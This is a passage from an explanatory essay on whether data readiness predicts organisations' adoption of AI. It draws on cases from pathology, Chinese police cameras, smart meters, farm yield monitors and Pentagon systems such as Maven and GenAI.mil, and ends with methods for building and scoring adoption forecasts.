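Suppose a laboratory wants a model to find cancer on breast biopsy slides. The team first chooses the labels, such as "cancer", "no cancer" and "can't tell", and writes a guide with examples of difficult cases. Software draws a sample of slides and removes the patients' names. Two pathologists then label each slide without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreements. The team sets aside some labelled slides for testing and trains the model on the rest. When the model's answer differs from the label, someone checks which is wrong. If the laboratory buys a new scanner or changes its stain, the team needs to label new slides to check that the model still works.

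Having two pathologists label every slide doubles the cost, but it shows how far anyone can trust the labels. Suppose each pathologist marks 10 of the same 100 slides as cancer, and 5 of those slides are the same. They agree on 90 slides, which sounds reassuring. However, two people who each picked 10 slides at random would agree on 82 on average. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

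κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two pathologists' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model trained on either pathologist's answers would learn to repeat many judgements that the other would reject.

The cost is roughly the number of items, times the number of readers per item, times the minutes each reading takes, times the reader's pay. Suppose the laboratory labels 10,000 slides with two readings of six minutes each, and pays $150 an hour. The bill is $300,000 before anyone settles a disagreement. If one slide in fifty shows cancer, the laboratory gets only 200 examples of cancer for its money, or $1,500 each. If the pathologists also have to outline each tumour, and a reading then takes half an hour, the bill rises to $1.5 million. (These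 numbers are invented.)

Expert labels for medical images are expensive. Few people can provide them, and those people also have patients to treat. Experts disagree on hard cases, so one opinion isn't enough, and the most important cases are often rare. Sometimes even an expert can't tell from the image, and the answer becomes clear only after surgery or months of follow-up.

Organisations can avoid much of this cost if their ordinary work already produces labels. For example, a pathologist's report gives the diagnosis for a slide, but not where the tumour is on it. Lee and Youn note that newer training methods can learn from such diagnoses without detailed outlines of the tumour. Models that need fewer labels reduce the cost further, but they don't reduce the cost of testing.

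### Police cameras and facial-recognition firms

The best evidence that data lead to more AI comes from China. Police forces there buy facial-recognition software from private firms, and a firm that wins a contract may get access to video from the force's street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether this access led firms to release more software, including products for commercial customers such as shops.

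Simply comparing firms with and without police contracts would mislead, because police forces probably choose better firms. Firms with contracts tend to be older and better funded, and they had already released more software. Winning a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, any of which might help a firm grow.

Beraja and colleagues therefore used a method called triple differences. They compared each firm's output before and after its first police contract, which removes the effect of firm traits that don't change, and allowed for the general trend among facial-recognition firms over the same months. They then compared firms by whether their first contract came from a place with many or few cameras per person. Both groups won police contracts, so the general benefits of winning one should largely cancel out, leaving the extra effect of more video.

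After adjusting for the general trend, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products three years after the contract than just before it, and firms with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more. The difference of about 1.9 products equals 20% of what firms had released before their contracts. It was already about 1.0 after one year, so the lag was short. Data-rich firms also released about 2.9 more products for government, which makes it less likely that they just moved staff between government and commercial work.

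The method assumes that without the extra data, the two groups would have grown at the same rate. Beraja and colleagues found no clear difference in the two years before the contract, although the estimates are imprecise enough to hide a modest one. The result barely changed when they allowed firms with different ages, funding and past output to grow at different rates. They also examined contract size, local wealth and the tasks involved, and tested firms whose first contract was outside their home province, where political connections should matter less. More firms bid for the data-rich contracts, and they bid lower, which suggests they valued the data.

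To sort software into government and commercial products, the researchers labelled 13,000 product descriptions by hand, trained a model on 90% of them and tested it on the rest. The model was right about 98% of the time on what a product did, but only 72% of the time on who it was for, partly because some descriptions don't mention a customer. If it had put many police products in the commercial group, some of the 1.9 extra commercial products should have been counted with the 2.9 government products. Beraja and colleagues report that the model was very accurate on government products and conservative in labelling products commercial, so this error is probably small.

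The researchers couldn't see how much video each firm received, so they used cameras per person as a stand-in. More importantly for a forecaster, they counted AI firms' products, not the organisations that used them. Data held by one organisation seem to have helped suppliers build tools for others. A shop with no camera archive could then buy facial recognition, so its data readiness would have been a poor guide to whether it could adopt the technology.

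### Smart meters

A smart meter records electricity use at least hourly and sends the readings to the electricity company at least daily. The United States had 6.7 million smart meters in 2007 (4.7% of all meters) and 128.4 million in 2023 (76.8%), according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from FERC, the federal energy regulator. Judged by sensor coverage, US electricity companies are very well prepared to use AI.

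Utilities mostly installed smart meters for purposes other than data analysis. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Leveraging AMI Networks and Data* (2019), the original business cases typically focused on ending manual meter reading and avoiding van trips. A company could get those savings without analysing the hourly readings.

Gold, Waters and York surveyed 52 large utilities for *Leveraging Advanced Metering Infrastructure To Save Energy* (2020) and concluded that many were making too little use of their smart-meter data. They blamed departments that didn't share information, a shortage of skilled staff, disputes over access to the data, and trouble explaining the benefits. ACEEE, the research group that published the survey, reports in *Smart Meters Gain Popularity, but Most Utilities Don’t Optimize Their Potential* (2020) that 21 utilities had two to four of the six energy-saving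 uses in the survey and seven had only one. These counts are rough, since Southern California Edison first reported one use and later said it had all six.

Incentives seem to be a large part of the problem. Gold and colleagues recommend that regulators tie what shareholders earn from smart meters to the benefits customers receive. Without such a rule, an electricity company that helps customers use less may lose sales and gain little in return.

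Electricity prices that vary by time of day are a simple use of hourly data that doesn't require AI. In 2023 about 18.2 million customers were on such prices, roughly one for every seven smart meters. Enrolment can rise quickly when a company decides to act. In the region that includes Michigan, it rose by 1.5 million in one year, mostly because of one utility, Consumers Energy, while the number of smart meters rose by only 660,000.

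Utilities may be late adopters rather than permanent exceptions. Energy Central's *Here's how North American utilities are using AI* reports a survey by Itron in which 41% of utilities said they had fully integrated AI and analytics, up from 25% a year earlier. Itron sells smart meters, and its survey groups AI with other analysis, so the figures probably overstate AI use. Gridtechpedia's *smart meter* entry describes newer meters that stream frequent voltage readings, can analyse some data themselves, and are already improving operations. Demand for such tools may be growing too. EPRI Journal (2026) reports that 82% of respondents to a utility survey ranked being able to see what is happening on the grid among their top investment priorities, as solar panels and data centres make the grid harder to run.

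Smart meters became the majority of American meters only in 2017. In radiology, the gap between the adoption of a common format and the surge of AI devices was longer than the time since then, so it is too early to conclude that meter data won't lead to AI.

### Yield monitors on farms

A yield monitor measures the flow of grain through a combine harvester while a satellite receiver records the machine's position. Together they can map how much each part of a field yielded. Farmers in the United States have been able to buy them since the early 1990s.

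In a 2016 report for the US Department of Agriculture, David Schimmelpfennig estimated from 2010 and 2012 surveys that about half of corn and soybean farms used yield monitors, but only about a quarter turned the readings into maps. Between roughly a sixth and a quarter used soil maps or machines that vary the amount of seed or fertiliser across a field. Use of these machines has grown since, but many farmers at the time were clearly collecting readings that never changed what they did.

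A yield map can show that the north corner of a field did badly, but not why. The cause might be poor soil, standing water or weeds, and a corner that floods in a wet year may do best in a dry one. The harvest gives the farmer an accurate label for each spot, but the farmer has no record of what that spot would have yielded with more fertiliser. To find out, the farmer would have to vary the treatment, for example by giving alternate strips different amounts, and repeat the trial over several seasons. In much of the country a field produces one harvest a year, so a useful dataset takes years to build.

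The rewards are also small. Schimmelpfennig estimated that each of the main precision technologies raised a corn farm's operating profit by about 1% to 3%, so a farmer might reasonably decide that more time at the computer isn't worth it.

### Why recording led to AI in some fields but not others

A few conditions seem to separate the fields where AI followed from those where it mostly hasn't.

| Field | Common data format | Recorded outcome to learn from | Supplier that builds AI into existing tools | Someone paid to act on the result |
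|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk prediction | Largely, within one vendor's system | Yes | Yes, the record vendor | Yes |
| Radiology | Yes | Yes, in reports | Yes, scanner makers and others | Yes |
| Pathology | Late | Yes, in reports | Few | Yes |
| Chinese police cameras | Largely | Partly | Yes, contracted AI firms | Yes |
| Smart meters | Partly | Seldom for causes | Only recently | Often not |
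| Yield monitors | Varies by maker | Yield, but not its cause | Partly | Yes, but the gain is small |

*A rough judgement for each field, based on the cases above and general knowledge of the equipment.*

In the threshold model, a common format and labels that come from ordinary work lower K, the cost of preparing data. A supplier that adds AI to software an organisation already runs lowers the fixed cost F. Payment affects B, the value of the task, and smart meters do worst on B. The threshold depends on what saving electricity is worth to the company that owns the data, though it may also be worth a lot to customers and to the country.

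The supplier and the data format have the strongest evidence of an effect on AI use. Epic's customers used more AI than similar hospitals that also had electronic records. Pathology had expert diagnoses and paid specialists but lagged far behind radiology in using AI. Even these two conditions overlap, since pathology lacked both an early format and a large group of equipment makers ready to add AI.

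A more basic weakness of the table is that the conditions were listed only after these fields had adopted AI or failed to, and with six fields and four conditions it is easy to find a pattern that fits. A fair test would score new fields before AI arrives. Military imagery, where sensors are plentiful and the buyer has money, is an obvious candidate, as are many water companies. The coastal company's pressure gauges are much like smart meters, but its crews record why each pipe burst, so the table's conditions would lead us to expect more use of AI there, provided someone at the company gains from finding leaks early.

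## What does military adoption show?

Armed forces collect far more data than their analysts can review, so they are a good place to test whether plentiful data leads to AI adoption. They also strictly limit who may see the data and can order people to use a tool, which helps separate the effect of data from the effects of access rules and orders.

Project Maven, a US military AI programme, started in 2017 with drone video that people labelled by hand, and its software now gives commanders a shared digital map of a war. GenAI.mil, a website where military staff can use commercial chatbots, needed almost none of the military's own data. It had a million users within two months, while Maven still had only hundreds seven years after it began.

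### Where AI should work, in theory

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, have the best-known theory of where military AI will succeed. Their 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a truck. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as how much risk of hitting the wrong truck is acceptable. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that must go with it. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that militaries may have too little of both in war.

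| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

*Adapted from Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 paper.*

A payroll office has years of past payments and a clear standard for a correct one, whereas a commander deciding whether to widen a war has few comparable cases, no agreed measure of success, and an enemy with good reason to corrupt the data or change the problem. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article, draws the related conclusion that military AI is more likely to appear in more institutionalised settings, where rules and routines already exist.

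The theory is about where AI works well, which isn't always where organisations adopt it first. The Pentagon started with the battlefield and reached office work later, whereas a forecaster who read the table as a timetable would have expected the reverse.

### Project Maven

Gregory Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Maven began after outside experts advised the Pentagon to look for a narrow problem with a lot of data, where an occasional failure wouldn't be a disaster. Drone video fitted well. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's recordings, and nobody looked at most of the footage.

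Project Maven began in April 2017 with six people and cost about $70 million. It had excellent sensor coverage but no labelled data, so people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. Building the labelling pipeline took about half a year. The Pentagon had spent billions on cloud computing, but none of it suited AI, so the team also built its own computing clusters. By early December the first models were helping analysts on real drone missions.

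Getting people to use the models took much longer. Allen reported strong praise from users in 2017, but the journalist Katrina Manson later found that special operators in Somalia thought the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of her book. The models sometimes helped. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of the detections were wrong. Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018, though many potential users remained reluctant.

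The next step was to connect the data. Analysts had been checking several separate systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, said analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts these sources on one map. The version used by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

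In written testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's AI chief said that even the best computer-vision models achieve nothing inside a workflow of PowerPoint slides and disconnected screens (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Results improved when engineers sat with the analysts and built the software around how the analysts made decisions.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find possible targets and pass their locations to the Ukrainians, sending 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Kraus describes this as arguably Maven's breakthrough. But the system still had only "hundreds" of users in May 2024, when Breaking Defense (2024) reported a contract worth up to $480 million to expand it to "thousands".

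After that, the number of users rose quickly. CSIS put it at more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said there were about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The software has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to Stanley (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

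Outside assessments are mostly favourable. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise is easier than a war, and CSIS gives no error rate for the current system and relies partly on Palantir's own documents. Officials differ on how much AI decides. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that people still draw up the target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helps choose the timing and the forces.

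### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on the Pentagon's unclassified network on 9 December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini models. Staff who logged in that day saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Two months later, the site had over a million users, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (an older name that the Defense Department now also uses). By then, five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

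In June 2026 Michael said that the number of AI users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, out of a workforce of 3.5 million. He described the 1.5 million as "using AI every day", and *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (The Next Web) reported them as daily users. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) instead treated them as everyone who uses AI, or 43% of the workforce.

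Rogelberg's reading is almost certainly right. On 23 June the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), said that over 1.6 million people had used the site and had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in its first six months. If an average of a million people had sent one prompt on each of the roughly 125 working days in that period, the total would have been about 125 million.

A further problem is that later user counts are hard to reconcile. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the count at nearly 1.7 million in early July. In late September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quoted Mazol as saying that 1.7 million people had used the site. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more than 2 million for a single week.

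| When reported, 2026 | Figure | What it seems to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million | Everyone who has used the site | Department of War |
| June | 1.5 million | Probably everyone who has used it | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Everyone who has used it | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Everyone who has used it | Kelley |
| 23 September | 1.7 million | Everyone who has used it | Harper |
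| 23 September | About 500,000 | People using it nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The last figure can't be right if only 1.7 million people had ever used the site. Mazol was probably repeating a number from the summer. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, which may have brought in more people. If two million is right, 57% of the workforce used the site that week by Michael's count of 3.5 million workers, or 67% by Mazol's count of 3 million.

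The half a million frequent users are the best evidence of deep adoption, but "frequent" is loosely defined. Mazol described them as people who "seem to be" using AI almost every day. If each had sent one prompt every working day, they would have produced about 60 million prompts in six months, which only just fits the official total of tens of millions. Either they send very few prompts each, or many became frequent users after June.

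Counts of AI agents built on the site are even harder to interpret. An official gave a figure of 100,000 in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. Stanley gave over 60,000 in testimony in May, and CDAO gave "hundreds of thousands" in June. Stanley may have counted only agents that people had put to use. None of the figures shows how many agents people still use.

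Most of the reported uses are office tasks, such as drafting job descriptions and summarising meetings. Michael's most impressive example is a yearly report to Congress that AI could draft in five hours, instead of the 200 it would otherwise take staff. The Next Web points out that the Pentagon has published no error rates or other assessment of the site's output.

### The state of the Pentagon's data

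By official measures, much of the Pentagon's data is in poor shape. Rogelberg notes that the department has never passed a financial audit. The first audit of the whole department covered 2018, and auditors have repeatedly been unable to get enough reliable records to check what the department says it owns. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also examined the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders across the services. In April 2025, according to CSIS, the GAO criticised restrictive data rules and duplicated work and found no framework for tracking progress.

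Leaders have ordered staff more than once to share data. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, declared that data belong to the whole department and told every part of it to list its data in a common catalogue. The AI strategy of January 2026 again told every part to publish its catalogue, which suggests that the first order hadn't been enough. Stanley testified that two of the strategy's projects are also meant to remove barriers between military and intelligence data, which fall under different laws.

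The department is also splitting up its central data platform, Advana, which grew out of work on the audits. Stanley says that Advana will continue to support finance and auditing, while a new War Data Platform will serve combat and intelligence. Separating them may help commanders get data faster, but it also means that the department will have no single level of readiness for a forecaster to measure. (On 13 November 2026 the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America, so the next official figures may come under a new name.)

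Logistics, a field that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected to suit AI best, seems to have the weakest data. They listed its data as plentiful because peacetime bureaucracy gives it structure. Harper reports that in September 2026 Stanley told a conference the department was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at understanding its whole data architecture or connecting its supply chains back to procurement. A large bureaucracy can produce enormous numbers of records that nobody can combine. Goldfarb and Lindsay's category of plentiful data doesn't account for whether records can be combined, but the broader idea of data readiness does.

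### What data readiness would have forecast

In 2017, sensor coverage alone suggested that the Pentagon would quickly adopt AI for drone video, but the state of its labels and data infrastructure justified a more cautious forecast. Labels turned out to be a small obstacle because the Pentagon had money and could assign people to the work. Connecting the data and fitting the software to users' jobs took years.

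Data readiness did better at predicting which task would come first. The Pentagon chose drone video partly because it had so much footage. Tactical intelligence then adopted AI faster than logistics, as a forecaster would have predicted from the state of their data. However, this is only one department, and tactical users also had more urgent needs.

GenAI.mil spread quickly, although the failed audits would have suggested slow adoption. The threshold model would not have made that prediction, because drafting a job description or polishing a letter needs hardly any internal data. The old way of preparing data for AI would also have been a poor guide. Craig Martell, an earlier Pentagon AI chief, said that 90% of the work in building a model is labelling or formatting data, AFCEA reported. That may be true for a model like Maven's, but staff who use GenAI.mil don't have to build a model.

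A forecast based on model capability would also have got the date of military adoption wrong. Chatbots could draft memos soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, three years before GenAI.mil opened. In the meantime, Pentagon staff had mostly in-house tools, which only about 80,000 people used.

Data may matter more as people use GenAI.mil for harder work. In Michael's example of the report to Congress, someone still has to find and upload the papers. In June 2026 CDAO moved its search tool for over 50,000 defence policy documents from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil. GenAI.mil's answers are therefore starting to depend on how well officials keep the department's own records.

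### Ukraine's battlefield footage

The war in Ukraine has produced data quickly. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022. It took in footage from more than 15,000 drone crews and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Watching all of it once would take a thousand full-time workers about a year, so labelling even a small part by hand would be a large project.

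In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the country would set up a system for allies to train AI models on its combat data. Allies also share data with Ukraine. Stanley describes a shared online environment that hosts the War Data Platform and that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine.

As with the Chinese police cameras, the organisations that use AI can be different from the one that collects the data. An allied army with no recent war footage could buy a model trained on Ukraine's, so its own sensors would be a poor guide to whether it can adopt one. But Goldfarb and Lindsay's warning applies here, since old footage becomes less useful when an enemy changes equipment or habits. A buyer may need a continuing supply of footage, which would give Ukraine a stronger position than selling its archive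 once.

### Permission, orders and war

Permission seems to explain most of GenAI.mil's growth. When 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, they were about 2% of its workforce. In the household poll taken the month before the launch, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Pentagon's staff were presumably not that much less interested. Michael said many of them already used chatbots at home, but the rules were unclear and "It just wasn't available at work." In December 2025, most people's records and the abilities of the best chatbots stayed the same, but the staff gained access to chatbots on their work computers.

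Permission matters for Maven too. Mazol says the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, so it can have labelled data but no computer it is allowed to train on. Suppliers can also refuse, as Google did when it decided not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models had provided the system's language abilities, refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. CSIS reports that Anthropic is challenging this in court. A forecaster would not have predicted either company's break with the Pentagon from model scores or the Pentagon's data.

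Military staff got access to GenAI.mil and orders to use it at the same time, which makes the effect of the orders harder to isolate. One official told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" work onto the platform and that staff felt pressure to use it. If that pressure had mainly produced people who signed in once to please a manager, we would expect unusually few regular users. By Mazol's figures, about 29% of users were near-daily users. The share was about the same in the household poll, where 41% of workers used generative AI and 12% used it every day. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the similarity suggests that orders didn't raise the number of users much beyond what ordinary interest would have produced.

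Orders seem to work less well for getting offices to share data than for getting staff to use a website. Staff can open a website in a few minutes, but publishing an office's records means that somebody has to clean them, answer questions about them and give up some control. Hicks's 2021 order evidently left much of that undone. Orders have done more for Maven where they came with money. In March 2026 a memo from the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, made the system a permanent programme with stable funding (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). From October the Marine Corps told its units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). This will raise the count of users, but having an account doesn't show that someone uses the system.

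Officials credit the Iran war for Maven's recent growth, but the user numbers only weakly support this. Maven's user count grew 2.5 times, from about 20,000 to about 50,000, in the eight months before January 2026. It doubled in the eight months after, which include the whole war. The earlier growth followed new contracts, so the number of licences the Pentagon bought may explain the user counts better than urgency does. However, growth might have slowed without the war.

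The war's effect is clearer in how much people used the system. Stanley testified that the amount of data the department's AI handled each day rose eightfold during the war, while the number of users rose fourfold. Stanley also gave a total of just over 50,000 users, about the same as in January, so the fourfold figure may count only active users or only those working on the conflict. Each user seems to have used more data.

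Urgency also improved the data. During the war, Stanley's teams set up two-way sharing of logistics and personnel records between systems that had not exchanged them before, and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. The readiness of those records followed the need for AI. A forecaster who graded them in January 2026 would have marked them down for a fault that the department fixed within months once commanders needed the records.

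## How would a forecast based on data readiness be built and tested?

A forecaster could test data readiness by using it to estimate each organization's chance of adopting AI by a set date, recording the estimates, and checking after that date whether they were more accurate than simpler forecasts. The forecaster has to define adoption and choose the organizations in advance, because these choices can determine which forecast seems most accurate.

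### Building the forecast

The forecaster first has to specify the outcome and the date. A forecast that 40% of American firms would use AI by early autumn 2026 would have been far too high by the Census Bureau's count and too low by the payments index that the FRED Blog describes. The wording of the question also matters, since a forecast of 12% made in the summer of 2025 would have looked badly wrong that November, when the Census Bureau broadened its question. A usable outcome would be, for example, "answers yes to this exact question in December 2027".

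The outcome should also specify what the organisation uses AI for, because readiness depends on the purpose. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) describes an organisation that was ready to use AI for searching its documents and writing reports, but not for forecasting, because nobody had linked its historical data. Several of the recent studies tabulated in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) record whether a firm uses AI but not what for. For water companies, "uses AI to choose which pipes to inspect" would be a better outcome than "uses AI".

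Next, the forecaster records each organisation's data readiness for that use, its management quality, its size and its sector. This has to happen before the forecast period starts, since organisations often improve their data after they adopt AI. The forecaster excludes organisations that already use AI for the task, because there is no adoption left to predict.

The forecaster can enter model capability as one number for each half-year, shared by all organisations, because capability is the same for most buyers at any moment and rises over time. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that because nearly everyone can get the best models, differences in results between organisations must come from differences in their ability to absorb new technology. This claim is too strong, since organisations also differ in what a task is worth to them and what regulators allow.

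A standard way to combine these is a hazard model, which estimates the chance h that an organisation that has not yet adopted will do so in the next period:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + b·d + c·q + (terms for management, size and sector)

Here d is the organisation's readiness and q is model capability, both from 0 to 1 as in the threshold model. A statistician estimates a, b and c from past adoption. Suppose the estimates are a = −3, b = 2 and c = 2, and the coastal and inland water companies are alike except that their readiness is 0.8 and 0.2. With q at 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.4 for the coastal company, which converts to a 40% chance of adopting in the next six months. For the inland company it is −1.6, or 17%. If a better model raises q to 0.8, the chances become 55% and 27%. Even at a steady 17% every six months, the inland company would have about an even chance of adopting within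 two years. (All these numbers are invented.)

Adding a term e·d·q would let the effect of readiness change as models improve. In the threshold model, a better AI model adds most value for well-prepared organisations, which suggests e is positive. If better models mainly help organisations cope with messy records, e would be negative. Estimating e would therefore help to predict whether readiness will matter less in future.

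Estimating c is much harder. Every organisation faces the same q, so the only evidence about c is how adoption changed over time, and the Census Bureau has asked about AI for only about six half-years. Prices fell and staff gained experience over the same years, so the estimate of c would include those effects too. To test capability more fairly, the forecaster could replace q with a score, similar to exposure, for how well current models do the tasks common in each sector. A publisher and a pipe-laying firm would then get different scores.

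### Scoring the forecast

A model can fit the organisations it was built on and still fail on others. The forecaster should therefore leave out some organisations, perhaps a fifth, when building the model, then test whether it can use readiness to identify the adopters among them. To test whether the forecast also gets the pace of adoption right, the forecaster should stop the data at, say, the end of 2025 and predict 2026. If several organisations belong to one parent company, they should all be left out together. Otherwise, a headquarters decision that applied to all of them would reveal the outcomes the model is supposed to predict.

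The usual measure of success is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Adoption counts as 1 and non-adoption as 0, so a perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives an organisation a 70% chance of adopting and it does, the gap is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. If it doesn't, the gap is 0.7 and its square is 0.49.

Suppose four of ten organisations adopt AI. A forecaster who knows nothing about them individually gives each a 40% chance. The squared error is 0.36 for each adopter and 0.16 for each of the other six, which averages to 0.24. Another forecaster measures readiness and gives the five best-prepared organisations a 70% chance and the other five a 10% chance. Three of the best-prepared organisations and one of the others adopt, so the average squared error is 0.21.

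Both forecasters expected four adopters in total (five times 70% plus five times 10% is four). Readiness data improved the forecast of which organisations would adopt, but not of how many.

Now suppose a much better model comes out and eight organisations adopt, including all five well-prepared ones. Both forecasters still expected four adoptions. The table adds two forecasts from people who anticipated the new model and expected eight.

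| Forecast | Score if four adopt | Score if eight adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for all ten | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 70% for the five well-prepared, 10% for the rest | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 80% for all ten | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 95% for the five well-prepared, 65% for the rest | 0.36 | 0.12 |

*Invented example. Lower scores are better.*

If eight adopt, a forecaster who ignored readiness but got the total right does much better than one who measured readiness but got the total wrong. The best forecast uses readiness and gets the total right. A single Brier score combines accuracy on the total with accuracy on the ranking, so it helps to report them separately. Comparing the expected and actual number of adopters tests the total. A test of the ranking is how often a randomly chosen adopter had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-adopter, counting ties as half. In the case with four adopters, this happens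 about 71% of the time.

Ten organisations are far too few to test the forecast properly. If two organisations in each group had adopted, instead of three in one and one in the other, the readiness forecast would have scored 0.33, much worse than giving every organisation a 40% chance.

Scores from different groups of organisations can't be compared either. In late 2023, when 3.8% of American firms used AI, a forecaster could have earned a score of 0.037, which looks excellent, by giving every firm the same 3.8% chance of being a user. That forecast wouldn't have distinguished between firms at all. A score is informative only when compared with a baseline for the same organisations and dates.

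Use per employee needs its own forecast, separate from adoption. Chatterji and colleagues found that American public companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely than others to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but larger buyers used it less per employee. A model that applied the same weights to both would wrongly predict heavier use per employee at larger companies.

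### Baselines to beat

The simplest baseline forecast assumes that adoption stays at its current level. It will be too low while adoption is rising, but it can be hard to beat over a few months.

A fitted S-curve uses only the past trend, and its forecast depends heavily on which series the forecaster chooses. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits logistic curves to several series. Nine yearly figures from McKinsey's company survey give a speed of 0.25, and the share of American job adverts that mention AI gives 0.13, with a midpoint in 2030. The paper uses 0.85 for the adoption of AI agents in its leading regions. If these are yearly rates, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 18, 34 and 5 years respectively. The curve fitted to the McKinsey series also explains only 70% of its variation.

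A fitted curve also has a fixed ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that each new wave of capability raises the ceiling, so a single curve will forecast too little adoption. It proposes summing three curves, for older machine learning, generative AI and autonomous AI. That seems right about the past, but the forecaster has to guess the height, speed and date of the autonomous AI curve, because that wave has hardly begun. Three curves also require nine numbers, which is enough freedom to fit almost any past data and still produce almost any forecast.

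Trend forecasts would already have failed once in the Census data. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* used a program to find when the trend changed. AI use grew by 1.2 percentage points a year until about late August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year after that. Extending the earlier trend to October 2025, when about 10% of firms used AI, would have given a figure about 3.6 points too low. An S-curve that started at the same speed would have done hardly any better.

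### Asking the firms

The toughest baseline for a readiness forecast to beat is probably the firms' own plans for adopting AI. Managers know things that outsiders can't easily measure, including whether their records are good. If a readiness score doesn't improve a forecast that already includes each firm's plans, it would be easier to just ask firms what they plan to do.

The Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they expect to use AI during the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels for the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compares the answers from 2023 onwards with actual use six months later. According to BEA's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, businesses predicted their use within 2 percentage points on average, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

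Firms at first overestimated how fast AI adoption would grow. According to TechInformed, in the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then briefly grew faster than firms expected, and more recently expected and actual adoption have been close. Highfill and Samuels interpret this as firms learning to judge what they can use AI for, though they say a longer series is needed to confirm it.

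An average error of 2 points was large when only 4% of firms used AI. The national figures show how the plans compare with a forecast of no change. The earliest come from the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023).

| When firms were asked | Using AI then | Expecting to within six months | Using AI about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | About 5% |
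| Start of 2025 | 6–7% | About 9% | About 9% |
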